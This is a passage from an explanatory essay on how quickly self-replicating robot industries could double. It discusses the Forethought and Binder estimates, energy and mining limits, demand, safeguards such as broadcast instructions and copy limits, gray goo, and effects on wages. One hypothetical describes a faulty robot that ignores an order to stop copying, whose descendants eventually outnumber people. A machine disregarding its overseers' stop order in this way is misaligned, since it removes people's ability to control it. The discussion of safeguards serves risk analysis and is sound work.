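His growth rate of 15% a year has turned out too high for industrial robots and too low for robots as a whole. At that rate, installations of industrial robots would have quadrupled in a decade. They more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), so they grew by more than 7% a year but less than 15%. But the federation's 2025 figures for industrial, professional and consumer robots total about 35 million, and growing from 5 million to that total takes 19% a year. The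 19% figure is rough, since the federation changes its sample of service-robot suppliers each year and strongly discourages comparing editions.

If the total grew at Streondj's rate of 15% from now on, factories would make as many robots as there are births by about 2035, five years earlier than he forecast. Nearly all of them would be household machines such as vacuum cleaners.

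## How fast robots could double if they did all the work

Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that people build and staff the factories. If machines did every job, from mining to assembly, the pace would depend on how fast they could copy themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to estimate that speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. They call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

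An industrial explosion, in their sense, is accelerating growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They assume that AI can already do the mental work of top human experts, cheaply and in any quantity, and expect three stages:

- AI-directed human labour: people still do the physical work, while AI systems follow it through cameras and microphones and advise them as they go;
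- autonomous robot factories: robots and other machines replace people in all physical work, including making robots;
- nanotechnology: very small machines take over, because small things are quicker to build than large ones.

The first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Forethought multiplies a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs, which makes twelve, then rounds down. This gain comes only once because human productivity has a limit. From the second stage on, output can keep doubling because factories can build more robots to do the work.

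Even if robots did all the work, the replicator would be a whole network of factories, not a single robot. Machines in the network would make parts for one another, and together they could build another network. The network would include chip plants and bearing works, so it could make the parts, called vitamins, that a RepRap has to buy. It would also be enormous, perhaps as large as a good part of a country's industry. Most of its machines needn't look like robots, and Forethought's doubling times cover robots and other machines that do physical work.

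### Dividing capital by output

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One compares what US factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment. It added $2.6 trillion of value, which is roughly its sales minus what it paid for materials and other inputs. If all that value took the form of new capital, matching the existing stock would take:

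5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen it a little. The calculation also leaves out the cost of human labour, very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for this. Finally, they suppose that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less.

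The management factor affects the result most, and it is a guess. The division is also crude, because it assumes new machines sit idle until the entire second set is finished. If each one started work as soon as it was ready, the same figures would give 1.4 years. But the division also ignores wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, replacing it would take $0.54 trillion of the $2.6 trillion, and doubling would take 2.6 years instead of 2.1.

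A bigger problem is that much of what factories make isn't capital. A ketchup plant adds value, but it can't make a lathe. The estimate also assumes that mines and power stations can reproduce their own value as quickly as factories.

### Dividing a robot's price by its earnings

The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average worker, so it earns $240,000. They put its price at $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000:

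100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

They consider this doubling time too short for two reasons. The first is the cost of new factories. A robot's price today includes a small share of the cost of a factory that will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the robot population has to double in one year, the cost of the new factories has to be recovered in one year, so that part of the price is ten times as high.

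Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 goes on the factory and its equipment. For a doubling time of T years, the robot's earnings must cover the other $80,000 plus the enlarged factory share:

240,000 × T = 80,000 + 20,000 × (10/T)

The doubling time comes out to about 1.1 years, so the need for new factories alone more than doubles the original five months, even though factories account for only a fifth of the price.

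The second reason is that factories usually take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building new ones within weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. Both problems shrink at a doubling time of around two years, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's current price.

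Davidson and Hadshar are right to give this method less weight, because earning the price of a robot is different from making one. A taxi may earn its price in a year, but that money can buy another taxi only because a car industry already exists. The $240,000 also depends on human wages, which would probably fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs.

The note's main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Starting from 100,000 humanoids, the crossover formula gives 16 years until robots outnumber people if the stock doubles every year, and 49 years if it doubles every three.

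### Industry by industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and other tables that list the equipment each industry holds. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together if they put everything they make into further growth. Von Neumann developed the method for this calculation and also worked out how a machine might copy itself.

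This calculation excludes the ketchup plant because ketchup isn't used to make machines. Machinery, now about 1% of US output, would rise to 17%. The table shows the doubling times as Binder adds one cost after another. They are converted from the growth rates in the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

| Costs included so far | Plants used as they are today | Plants run day and night |
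|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels get more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots and computers has little effect on how fast the economy can double. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy needs about a year to double. Steelworks, machine shops and power stations take far longer to reproduce than robots do, so a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy can grow.

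How much people consume matters much more. In a reply to readers' comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought acknowledges that its estimates assume all output is reinvested. If the share stayed at today's level of about 20%, a one-year doubling time would become five years, and 100,000 humanoids would take 82 years to multiply enough to outnumber people. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would push reinvestment much higher. He calculates that output would double every 20 months if 50% were reinvested.

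The first doubling would also be slower than later ones, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder models the change for the United States in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In his model, energy production takes roughly four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots starts near zero and passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run day and night. By the eighth year it is in the hundreds of millions. If there were 300 million robots by then and they kept doubling every year, they would outnumber people about 13 years after full automation.

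These calculations assume today's production methods, which companies chose because labour is expensive and machines last for decades. If robots made labour cheap, older methods could be better. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers but needs less machinery per tonne than a 2017 mill that employs five. Leaving out offices and driver's cabs would also help, as would building cheap machines that wear out quickly. With such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

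Binder's tables are better evidence than Forethought's two divisions because they record what industries use, and they support a first doubling time of one to three years. But they contain no evidence that machines will be able to do all the work. Vasco Grilo (2026) makes this criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* and thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

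### When each doubling is faster than the last

Products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. A learning curve describes how quickly this happens, for example by giving the number of times production must double before the cost halves. If robots take half as much work to make, the same workforce can build twice as many in the same time, so the robot population doubles in half the time.

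Nobody has a trustworthy learning curve for robots, so Forethought borrows from other industries:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. The investment company ARK Invest gives a figure of one doubling but doesn't publish the raw data.

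Take three doublings, the figure for the whole economy, and a first doubling time of one year. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. The total time is:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

The sum never exceeds six years, however many terms it has. Since each term stands for three more doublings, the number of robots in the model becomes infinite after six years. (If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, this would take 4.3 years.) If there are 100,000 humanoids at the start, robots outnumber people after about 5.9 years, compared with 16 years without any learning.

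| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Crossover, first doubling takes 1 year | Crossover, first doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 18 years |
| 5 | 8.9 years | 27 years |
| No learning | 16 years | 49 years |

An infinite number of robots is impossible, so the model must fail before the sixth year, and it is already hard to believe by the crossover. By then robots double every 11 days, and one doubling takes them from 3.3 billion to 6.6 billion. That would mean making about 300 million robots a day, along with the mines, power stations and factories to match. The early part of the curve is much easier to believe. The first six doublings take four and a half years and end with 6.4 million humanoids and a doubling time of three months.

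Forethought extends the same kind of extrapolation to the largest number of robots that the Earth could power. The doubling time there is a few days on its most cautious assumptions, a few hours on its middle ones and less than a second on its most aggressive. The last figure is a good reason to distrust learning curves at that range, because they describe growth within the range of the data and the extrapolation covers a billionfold increase in production. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that factories, machines and infrastructure may have less favourable curves than robots, which could slow the robots' growth.

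### Rats, fruit flies and a speed limit

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in warm conditions they grow from egg to adult in a week. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could in theory become 202 adults in eight days. Rats are a more cautious comparison, and in good conditions their numbers double in about six weeks. Forethought therefore proposes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. At the rats' pace, 100,000 robots would outnumber people in less than two years.

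The note calls this an upper bound on speed, but one reader of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Aeroplanes, for example, fly faster than any bird. Forethought conceded the point. Machines might double faster than flies, or they might be slower because flies can't do industrial work such as building a steelworks.

Another reader argued that the comparison with animals is unfair, because a rat eats grain, which contains ready-made proteins and sugars, while a factory has to start with rock. The reader estimates that making machinery takes around 100 megajoules per kilogram, while turning food into an animal takes around one. Forethought replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days. But duckweed gets its materials from air and water in an already convenient form, and it doesn't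 need steel, copper or chips. Biology therefore shows that some complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not how fast an industrial network could do so.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that farming and then industry each made the world economy grow between 60 and 250 times faster than before. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he suggests that after another such jump it would double in between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his own factors gives a longer doubling time, between three weeks and three months. He is also extrapolating from very little evidence, since the factors come from only two transitions, or four counting his more speculative ones.

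### How long a solar panel takes to repay its energy

Several objections concern the parts of the network that are hardest to speed up. A solar panel needs time to generate as much energy as it took to make. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* put this energy payback time at one to four years and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. But if new panels start generating as soon as they are installed, a payback time of one year allows a doubling time of about eight months.

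Binder agrees that energy is the tightest constraint with current technology. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he models an all-electric, solar-powered economy and finds a payback time of 1.6 years for electricity generation, far longer than for steel or machine tools. In this model, the whole economy could double in about 1.4 years at best.

Binder argues that better panels would remove much of this limit. Most of a panel's weight helps it survive 25 years outdoors, which is pointless if the number of panels doubles every few months. He designs a minimal system of thin panels, batteries and power lines that would last one year, and calculates that it could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. The system could double in about 16 days, including the factories that make the equipment and the time needed to build them. Nobody has built it, and it relies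 on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Binder uses the design to argue that physics allows much faster growth in energy, but he adds that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more.

### The slowest part

A network can't keep growing faster than its slowest necessary part. One critic of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed to mines, which take more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies, nearly two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Forethought answered that a three-year construction time doesn't require a three-year doubling time. If robots double every year, planners can start building mines today to meet the demand they expect in three years, which would be eight times today's.

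Starting mines three years before they are needed works if robots double every year, provided somebody has the resources to build mines for eight times the current demand. It fails for much faster doublings. If robots double every six weeks, they double 26 times in three years, so planners would have to start mines for 67 million times the current demand.

Binder expresses the effect of delay in a simple model. Suppose capital could grow at a rate a if new equipment worked immediately, but it takes L years to come into use. The actual growth rate g is then:

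g = a × e^(−g × L)

The exponential term is there because the equipment that starts work today comes from a smaller economy, the one that existed L years ago. With a delay of six months, close to what Denain and Rivière give for a rushed Chinese factory, the results are:

| Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 5 weeks | 3.6 months |
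| 4 days | 7 weeks |

From the first row to the last, the machines become a hundred times as productive, but their population grows only about ten times as fast. Learning curves that make robots cheaper therefore speed up growth less and less unless construction also gets faster.

The need for human workers might also slow growth, if there are jobs that machines can't do. Binder thinks the delay would be smaller than it seems. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers who had lost the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But the workers would have to be in the right places with the right skills, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in the magazine Asterisk, in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person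 has to be in Chile.

### From a prototype to a billion

Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about when AI systems and their machines could keep growing without human help. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Even after there is a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

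Lee's main reason is reliability. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however cheap it is to make. He also gives an example of a machine that worked but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's small delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He adds that much of what staff know about running a chip plant has never been written down.

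Cotra replies that robots mainly lack good enough control, and that their bodies may be closer to adequate than Lee thinks. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful, and a steady trend in production would be a fair guide to the future. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten knowledge because automating those jobs would be profitable. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production has started. He doesn't think the same is true of repairs, and compares them with the last few errors in self-driving software, which took far longer to remove than the first 99%.

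Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years contradicts Forethought less than it seems to. Going from one prototype to 100 million robots takes about 27 doublings, and reaching a billion takes 30, so his forecast implies an average doubling time of four to nine months. The first several doublings are easy, since a company can build a thousand robots in a workshop. But even starting from 100,000 robots, reaching a billion in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 9 to 18 months, which is close to Forethought's estimate for robots that do all the work. Lee and Forethought disagree far more about when a robot good enough to start the process will exist. Lee says he would change his mind if the number of humanoids started growing quickly, even if they weren't very good.

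## What would slow or stop the growth

Exponential growth depends on the four conditions that Freitas and Merkle set: plentiful inputs, an outlet for waste, enough room, and machines that last long enough to copy themselves. When one of these fails, growth often slows instead of stopping, and the form it then takes depends on which condition failed.

### When a condition fails

Ecologists usually describe a shortage of inputs with the logistic equation:

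dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the number of machines, R is their growth rate without shortages, and K is the carrying capacity. While N is much smaller than K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. When N reaches half of K, each machine adds copies at half the original rate, and growth stops when N reaches K.

Most of the slowdown comes late, so whether the carrying capacity exceeds the human population matters far more than by how much. Suppose 100,000 humanoids could double every year and the carrying capacity were 10 billion. They would outnumber 8.2 billion people after 18.8 years, compared with 16.3 years if there were no limit. With a carrying capacity of 8 billion, they would never outnumber people.

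Waste can make growth linear, just as a fixed supply of chips does. If building each copy releases a fixed amount of heat, and the surroundings can absorb only so much heat a year, the whole population can build only a fixed number of copies a year.

Lack of room has a stranger effect. Picture a square factory that can't move, lives off the ground beneath it and builds each copy next door. Once it has neighbours on all four sides, it has nowhere to put another. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation that doubling lasts four generations for square factories, three for triangular ones and five for hexagonal ones. After a while only the factories at the edge can copy themselves. The edge moves outwards by about the same distance in each cycle, so the radius of the colony rises in step with time, and its area, and therefore the number of factories, rises with the square of time. For one layout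 of squares, the number after n cycles is:

P = 2n² − 6n + 8

After four cycles this gives 16 factories, the same as doubling. After ten it gives 148 instead of 1,024, and after 20 it gives 688 instead of more than a million. Reaching 8.2 billion factories would take about 64,000 cycles instead of 33.

Starting colonies at many distant sites postpones this slowdown until the colonies meet. Robots that can walk or be shipped avoid it for much longer, so the square law fits self-copying mines better than humanoids. If probes spreading between the stars copied themselves quickly, their travel speed would limit their spread, and their number would grow with the cube of time because they would be filling three dimensions.

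Besides wearing out, machines might compete for the same materials or strip one another for parts. Columbia's Truss Links can already take bars from one another. Freitas and Merkle compare this to the lynx and the snowshoe hare in Canada. When hares are plentiful, lynxes multiply until hares become scarce and the lynxes starve. Machines that consumed other machines could go through similar cycles and never approach the number that their energy supply would allow.

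### How many robots the Earth could power

Forethought estimates the Earth's carrying capacity from sunlight, because it expects energy to run short before raw materials do. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If 5% of that ran humanoids as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts, the number would be:

(0.05 × 2 × 10¹⁷) ÷ 100 = 10¹⁴ robots

10¹⁴ ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 12,000 robots for every person

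This estimate is very generous. If solar panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would have to cover a quarter of the planet, an area nearly as large as all its land. The estimate also leaves out power for the factories and mines. At 70 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 7 trillion tonnes, nearly 3,800 times the weight of the steel the world now makes in a year.

But robots could outnumber people even if this estimate is far too high. If only a thousandth of these robots were possible, there would still be 12 per person.

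Waste heat wouldn't stop robots from outnumbering people either. Solar-powered robots mostly release heat that the sunlight would have produced anyway. Even if the power came from fuel, 8.2 billion humanoids at 100 watts each would release only about 7% as much heat as all human energy use in 1998 (1.2 × 10¹³ watts, according to Freitas, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, 1999). The full 10¹⁴ robots would release more than 800 times the 1998 figure, so heat could become a serious problem long after robots outnumbered people.

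### Power and steel for 8.2 billion humanoids

For scale, one humanoid per person would add to a world electricity demand that was 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). The steel would have to come from a world output of 1.85 billion tonnes that year, according to Jardim's *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025* (2026).

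The table treats each robot as 70 kilograms of steel. The 500-watt row allows for robots less efficient than the human body, and the last row adds factories, mines and power plants, with their mass guessed at ten times that of the robots.

| Requirement | Amount | Compared with the world in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 100 watts each, day and night | 7,200 TWh a year | 23% of demand |
| Electricity at 500 watts each, day and night | 36,000 TWh a year | 113% of demand |
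| Steel for the robots | 574 million tonnes, once | 16 weeks' output |
| Steel for the robots and the industry behind them | 6.3 billion tonnes, once | 3.4 years' output |

All of these amounts are within reach. Solar output was 2,778 TWh in 2025 and has doubled roughly every three years, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. If it kept growing at that pace and all the added output went to robots, it could power 8.2 billion humanoids after five and a half years at 100 watts each, or after a little over 11 years at 500 watts.

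Adding electricity fast enough would be harder. World electricity demand rose by 849 TWh in 2025, enough to run about 970 million humanoids at 100 watts each. If robots doubled every year, 4.1 billion would be added in the last year before they outnumbered people, and those would need more than four times the 2025 increase. Power stations would have to be built much faster than they are today, though by then billions of robots could help.

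The magnets in the strongest electric motors would be harder to supply than steel, because they are made with rare-earth metals, which the world produces in far smaller quantities. At one kilogram of magnets per robot, 8.2 billion robots would need 8.2 million tonnes, many years' output at present rates. Manufacturers could use motors without such magnets, but these motors are generally heavier or less efficient.

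Robot production is still far below these limits. In 2025 the world added enough electricity to power hundreds of millions of humanoids, but Denain and Rivière estimate that only 16,000 were made. Parts such as reducers would run short long before power or steel, but manufacturers can make more of them if somebody funds the expansion.

### Who orders the robots

A factory makes robots because it has customers or expects to find them. In the steel industry, output has fallen for lack of orders even where mills could have made more. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* reports that steelmakers keep adding capacity while the share of it in use falls to levels the OECD considers unsustainable. Chinese output fell from 1,005 million tonnes in 2024 to 961 million in 2025, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026*. Chinese mills could have made the other 44 million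 tonnes, enough for some 630 million humanoids, but they had fewer orders.

Demand can limit robots to far fewer than the Earth could support. The logistic equation still applies if K, the limit on the population, is the number of robots that people will pay for. If that number is a billion, the population levels off at one robot for every eight people, however quickly robots can copy themselves.

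The ceiling would rise as robots got cheaper and more useful. One robot per person is plausible, since there are already that many mobile phones, but phones are much cheaper. At $30,000 each, the 4.1 billion robots of that last year would cost about $123 trillion, roughly what the whole world economy now produces in a year. Either robots would have to become far cheaper or the economy would have to grow enormously first. In an industrial explosion, the economy would grow that much because robots would produce the wealth that paid for more robots. But investors would finance another billion robots only if they expected the previous billion to have enough profitable work.

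Permits and laws could also slow growth. Mines and power lines need official approval, which robots can't speed up by working longer hours. Freitas and Merkle expect governments everywhere to regulate replicators very tightly. Forethought accepts that people may choose not to automate all physical work, but it also expects rival states to compete for the military technology that an industrial explosion would make possible. A ban in one country might only move the factories to another, and military demand for robots doesn't depend on consumers. Demand and law are the first obstacles that robots would meet, but they aren't permanent limits, because people can remove them.

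### If faster copiers left more copies

All of this assumes that robots copy themselves only when somebody asks them to, but evolution could change that. Freitas and Merkle, drawing on work by the biologist John Maynard Smith, list three requirements for evolution: things that multiply, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that pass to the next generation. Self-replicating machines meet the first two by design, and imperfect copying would supply the third.

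Suppose a fault lets one robot in a million double every six months, while the others double every year. If its descendants inherit the fault, their number relative to the others doubles each year, and after 20 years they are about half the population. Now suppose people order the robots to stop copying themselves once there are one million, but a fault makes one robot ignore the order. If its descendants inherit this fault and keep doubling every year, they number about a million after 20 years and outnumber people after 33, even with no other advantage.

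While people order the robots, a design spreads because customers like it, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. If robots copied themselves freely, a design would spread because it copied itself quickly and survived, even if it was useless to people. Ecologists find that empty surroundings favour producing many offspring with few resources put into each, while crowded surroundings favour producing a few well-made offspring that use resources efficiently. Robots might change in the same order, from machines that are quick and easy to copy to durable ones that use resources efficiently, as their numbers approached the carrying capacity.

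Robots are probably much worse at evolving than animals. Freitas and Merkle cite an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that living things evolve easily because small changes produced them. An engineer's design contains precise patterns that break when something changes, so a random error will usually produce a robot that doesn't work. A replicator can also use a checksum, a calculation that detects changes in its instructions, to avoid building from a faulty set.

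A checksum doesn't catch hardware errors. For example, a printer with a skewed frame can pass the skew on to its successor even though the file never changes. Somebody would have to inspect the machines to catch such errors.

### Safeguards against unwanted copies

The best-known rules for replicators come from the Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology organisation. Freitas and Merkle helped draft its guidelines in 1999 and 2000. The rules concern molecular machines, but most of the ideas would work for larger robots too.

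One way to control copying is to keep the instructions outside the machine. In a "broadcast architecture", a central computer transmits each step and the replicators carry it out, so copying stops when the transmission does. Freitas and Merkle note that living cells work in a similar way, with the nucleus sending chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. A machine without a blueprint is also simpler to copy, and its owner can quickly switch it to making something else.

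Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac* (1955) shows why the machines should need a signal to continue rather than a signal to stop. A network of automatic factories, set up during a war, keeps using up the country's minerals because the survivors have no way to tell it that the war is over.

Another safeguard is to make the machines depend on a single artificial fuel, or on supplied parts ("vitamins") that don't occur in nature. The owner controls the supply and still gets most of the benefit of self-replication. If a system makes a share C of its own mass, each tonne of supplied parts leads to 1/(1 − C) tonnes of machinery, which is ten tonnes when C is 90%. Today's laboratory robots have this protection by accident. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Hod Lipson said that runaway copying isn't an issue while people have to make the parts. That would change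 if robots could make parts from materials that other robots had collected.

Designers can also give a machine an expiry date, or a counter that cuts its power after a set number of copies. Freitas and Merkle warn that a limit on generations isn't a complete safeguard without a limit on copies per machine, and the reverse is also true. Even both limits together can be too loose. If each machine may build ten copies, and the tenth generation of descendants builds none, the total is:

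1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ ≈ 11.1 billion machines

The guidelines also recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it completely. The offspring then fails rather than working slightly differently and passing the difference on. Audit trails would let investigators trace where a machine came from.

These measures protect better against accidents than against owners who deliberately make more robots. A company that wants ten billion robots can keep broadcasting and supplying the parts. The guidelines also have no legal force. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines at the nanoscale, but the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

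### Gray goo

Building a humanoid robot requires mines, steelworks and chip plants. Gray goo, by contrast, would start from a single microscopic machine that could use plants, animals and bacteria, which contain the carbon to build more machines and the energy to run them. Ordinary rock would be a poor substitute because it provides hardly any energy.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates that the simplest nanoreplicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With no other limits, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

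The conditions for exponential growth fail well before that. Machines carried by the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to spread from one place to the whole planet, though releasing them at many sites could shorten this to hours or less. Some of the elements they need are also scarce. In the designs Freitas considers, a shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

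Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules. The machines would have to take about 20 months to convert all living things if they were to keep global warming to about 4°C and so perhaps avoid early notice. In a reply, McCluskey objects that they could cut living things into pieces first, which would be just as deadly, and release most of the heat later. Twenty months is therefore a better estimate of how long complete conversion would take than of how long people would have to respond.

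Nobody has built anything like this machine, and Freitas thinks it highly unlikely to arise by accident. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and wishes he had given it a less catchy name. He had meant to describe a worst case alongside the benefits of nanotechnology, but swarms of tiny robots took over the public debate. He still holds that physical law permits runaway replicators. But a desktop factory that can't copy itself would make molecular products more simply and efficiently, so manufacturers would have no reason to take on the difficult work of building a replicator. He worries more about what people would deliberately do with such factories while companies and states competed.

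## What a large robot population would change while robots are property

The political effect of a large robot population would depend on how much of the world's work, production and armed force the robots supplied, and on who directed them. Their numbers alone would give them no more power than mobile phones have. For example, ten million armed robots under one commander would be a bigger political problem than ten billion robot vacuum cleaners.

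Musk has suggested that control could be widely shared, and according to Jin, he says every person will be able to direct thousands of robots. But the 100 billion robots he forecasts for twenty years from now come to only about 12 per person. If 100 million people directed a thousand each, no robots would be left for the rest, almost 99% of humanity.

### Outproducing people without outnumbering them

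Gândul reports that Musk, when he forecast a billion humanoids at the G20 meeting, also said each would be five times as productive as a person, so together they would outproduce all of humanity. People would still outnumber those robots eight to one.

A billion such robots would do the work of 5 billion people. Only about 3.6 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people have jobs, so 720 million robots would be enough to do the work of all of them. According to iXBT, Musk similarly thinks 20 to 30 million robots could match the output of the American economy, because many Americans are studying or retired.

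| Work one robot does, compared with one worker | Robots needed to match all workers | People per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 720 million | 11 |
| Twice as much | 1.8 billion | 4.6 |
| The same | 3.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Half as much | 7.2 billion | 1.1 |

Even robots half as productive as a worker would match human output slightly before they matched the human population.

The factor of five comes mostly from working hours. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so a robot that never stopped would have to do about 19% more work per hour than a person to reach that factor. If charging and repairs took up a quarter of its time, it would have to do nearly 60% more. Nobody has shown that a humanoid can do either across a wide range of jobs.

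### When robots raise wages and when they lower them

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape partly covered by sea. People are best at the tasks on dry land, such as gourmet cooking, and machines are best at the ones under water. As machines get cheaper or more capable, the water rises. Workers whose tasks it covers lose out, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, for example, saddle makers earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more.

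So far the gains from automation have usually been larger than the losses. AEI's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover* describes a comparison of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, in which industrial robots tended to raise wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked, though there was some evidence that low- and middle-skilled workers worked fewer hours. Those robots could do only a few tasks. Hanson worries that machines may reach a point where a small further improvement lets them take over a huge number of jobs at once.

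He puts this into equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on labour and on two kinds of capital:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, made up of human work H and the work U of machines that can replace people. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. In Hanson's example α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. Competition sets the wage at αY/L.

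Musk's billion robots would add the equivalent of 5 billion workers to today's 3.6 billion, making labor, L, about 2.4 times as large. If nothing else changed, output would rise by only 24% and the wage would fall by almost half, because all those workers would share the same factories and roads. Musk expects general-purpose robots to multiply the world economy by ten or more, according to OKDIARIO, but that would take a lot of new capital besides the robots.

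Over a longer period, what happens to wages depends on the price of the machines. While machines can't replace people, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they can, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. In Hanson's model that cost is:

wage = (I + d) × P

P is the machine's price, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which that price falls. The falling price is a cost because a machine loses value as cheaper ones come out. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, does the job of one worker, and halves in price every two years, as Hanson assumes for computers. Then d is 0.35, and at 5% interest the wage is about $40,000 a year. Ten years later the robot costs $3,125 and the wage is about $1,250. If each robot did the work of five people, the wage would start at $8,000. Wages would probably fall more slowly than this, because robots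 contain steel and motors, which don't get cheaper as quickly as computers. But if robots could do every task and their price kept dropping, wages would eventually fall below what a person needs to live on.

Hanson allows one exception, for services that customers want a human to provide. If these kept labour's share of output at 5% instead of falling to zero, wages would rise with the economy again. In his example, output doubles every 27 months, so workers whose share had suddenly dropped from 25% to 5% would be back at their old wages after about five and a half years, and better off after that.

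The other weak point is the assumption that a robot's work is a perfect replacement for a person's. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy that could run without any human labour but still pays high wages, because people and machines together produce more than either could alone. Labour's share of income is still low, since machines produce so much more. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a model from October 2026, also finds that income from work can continue as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, provided that people's remaining work becomes productive enough.

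Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. In an example from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% increase in AI capital raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.38%, so labour's share falls by about 1%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages but also increase inequality, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

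### Who owns the first factories

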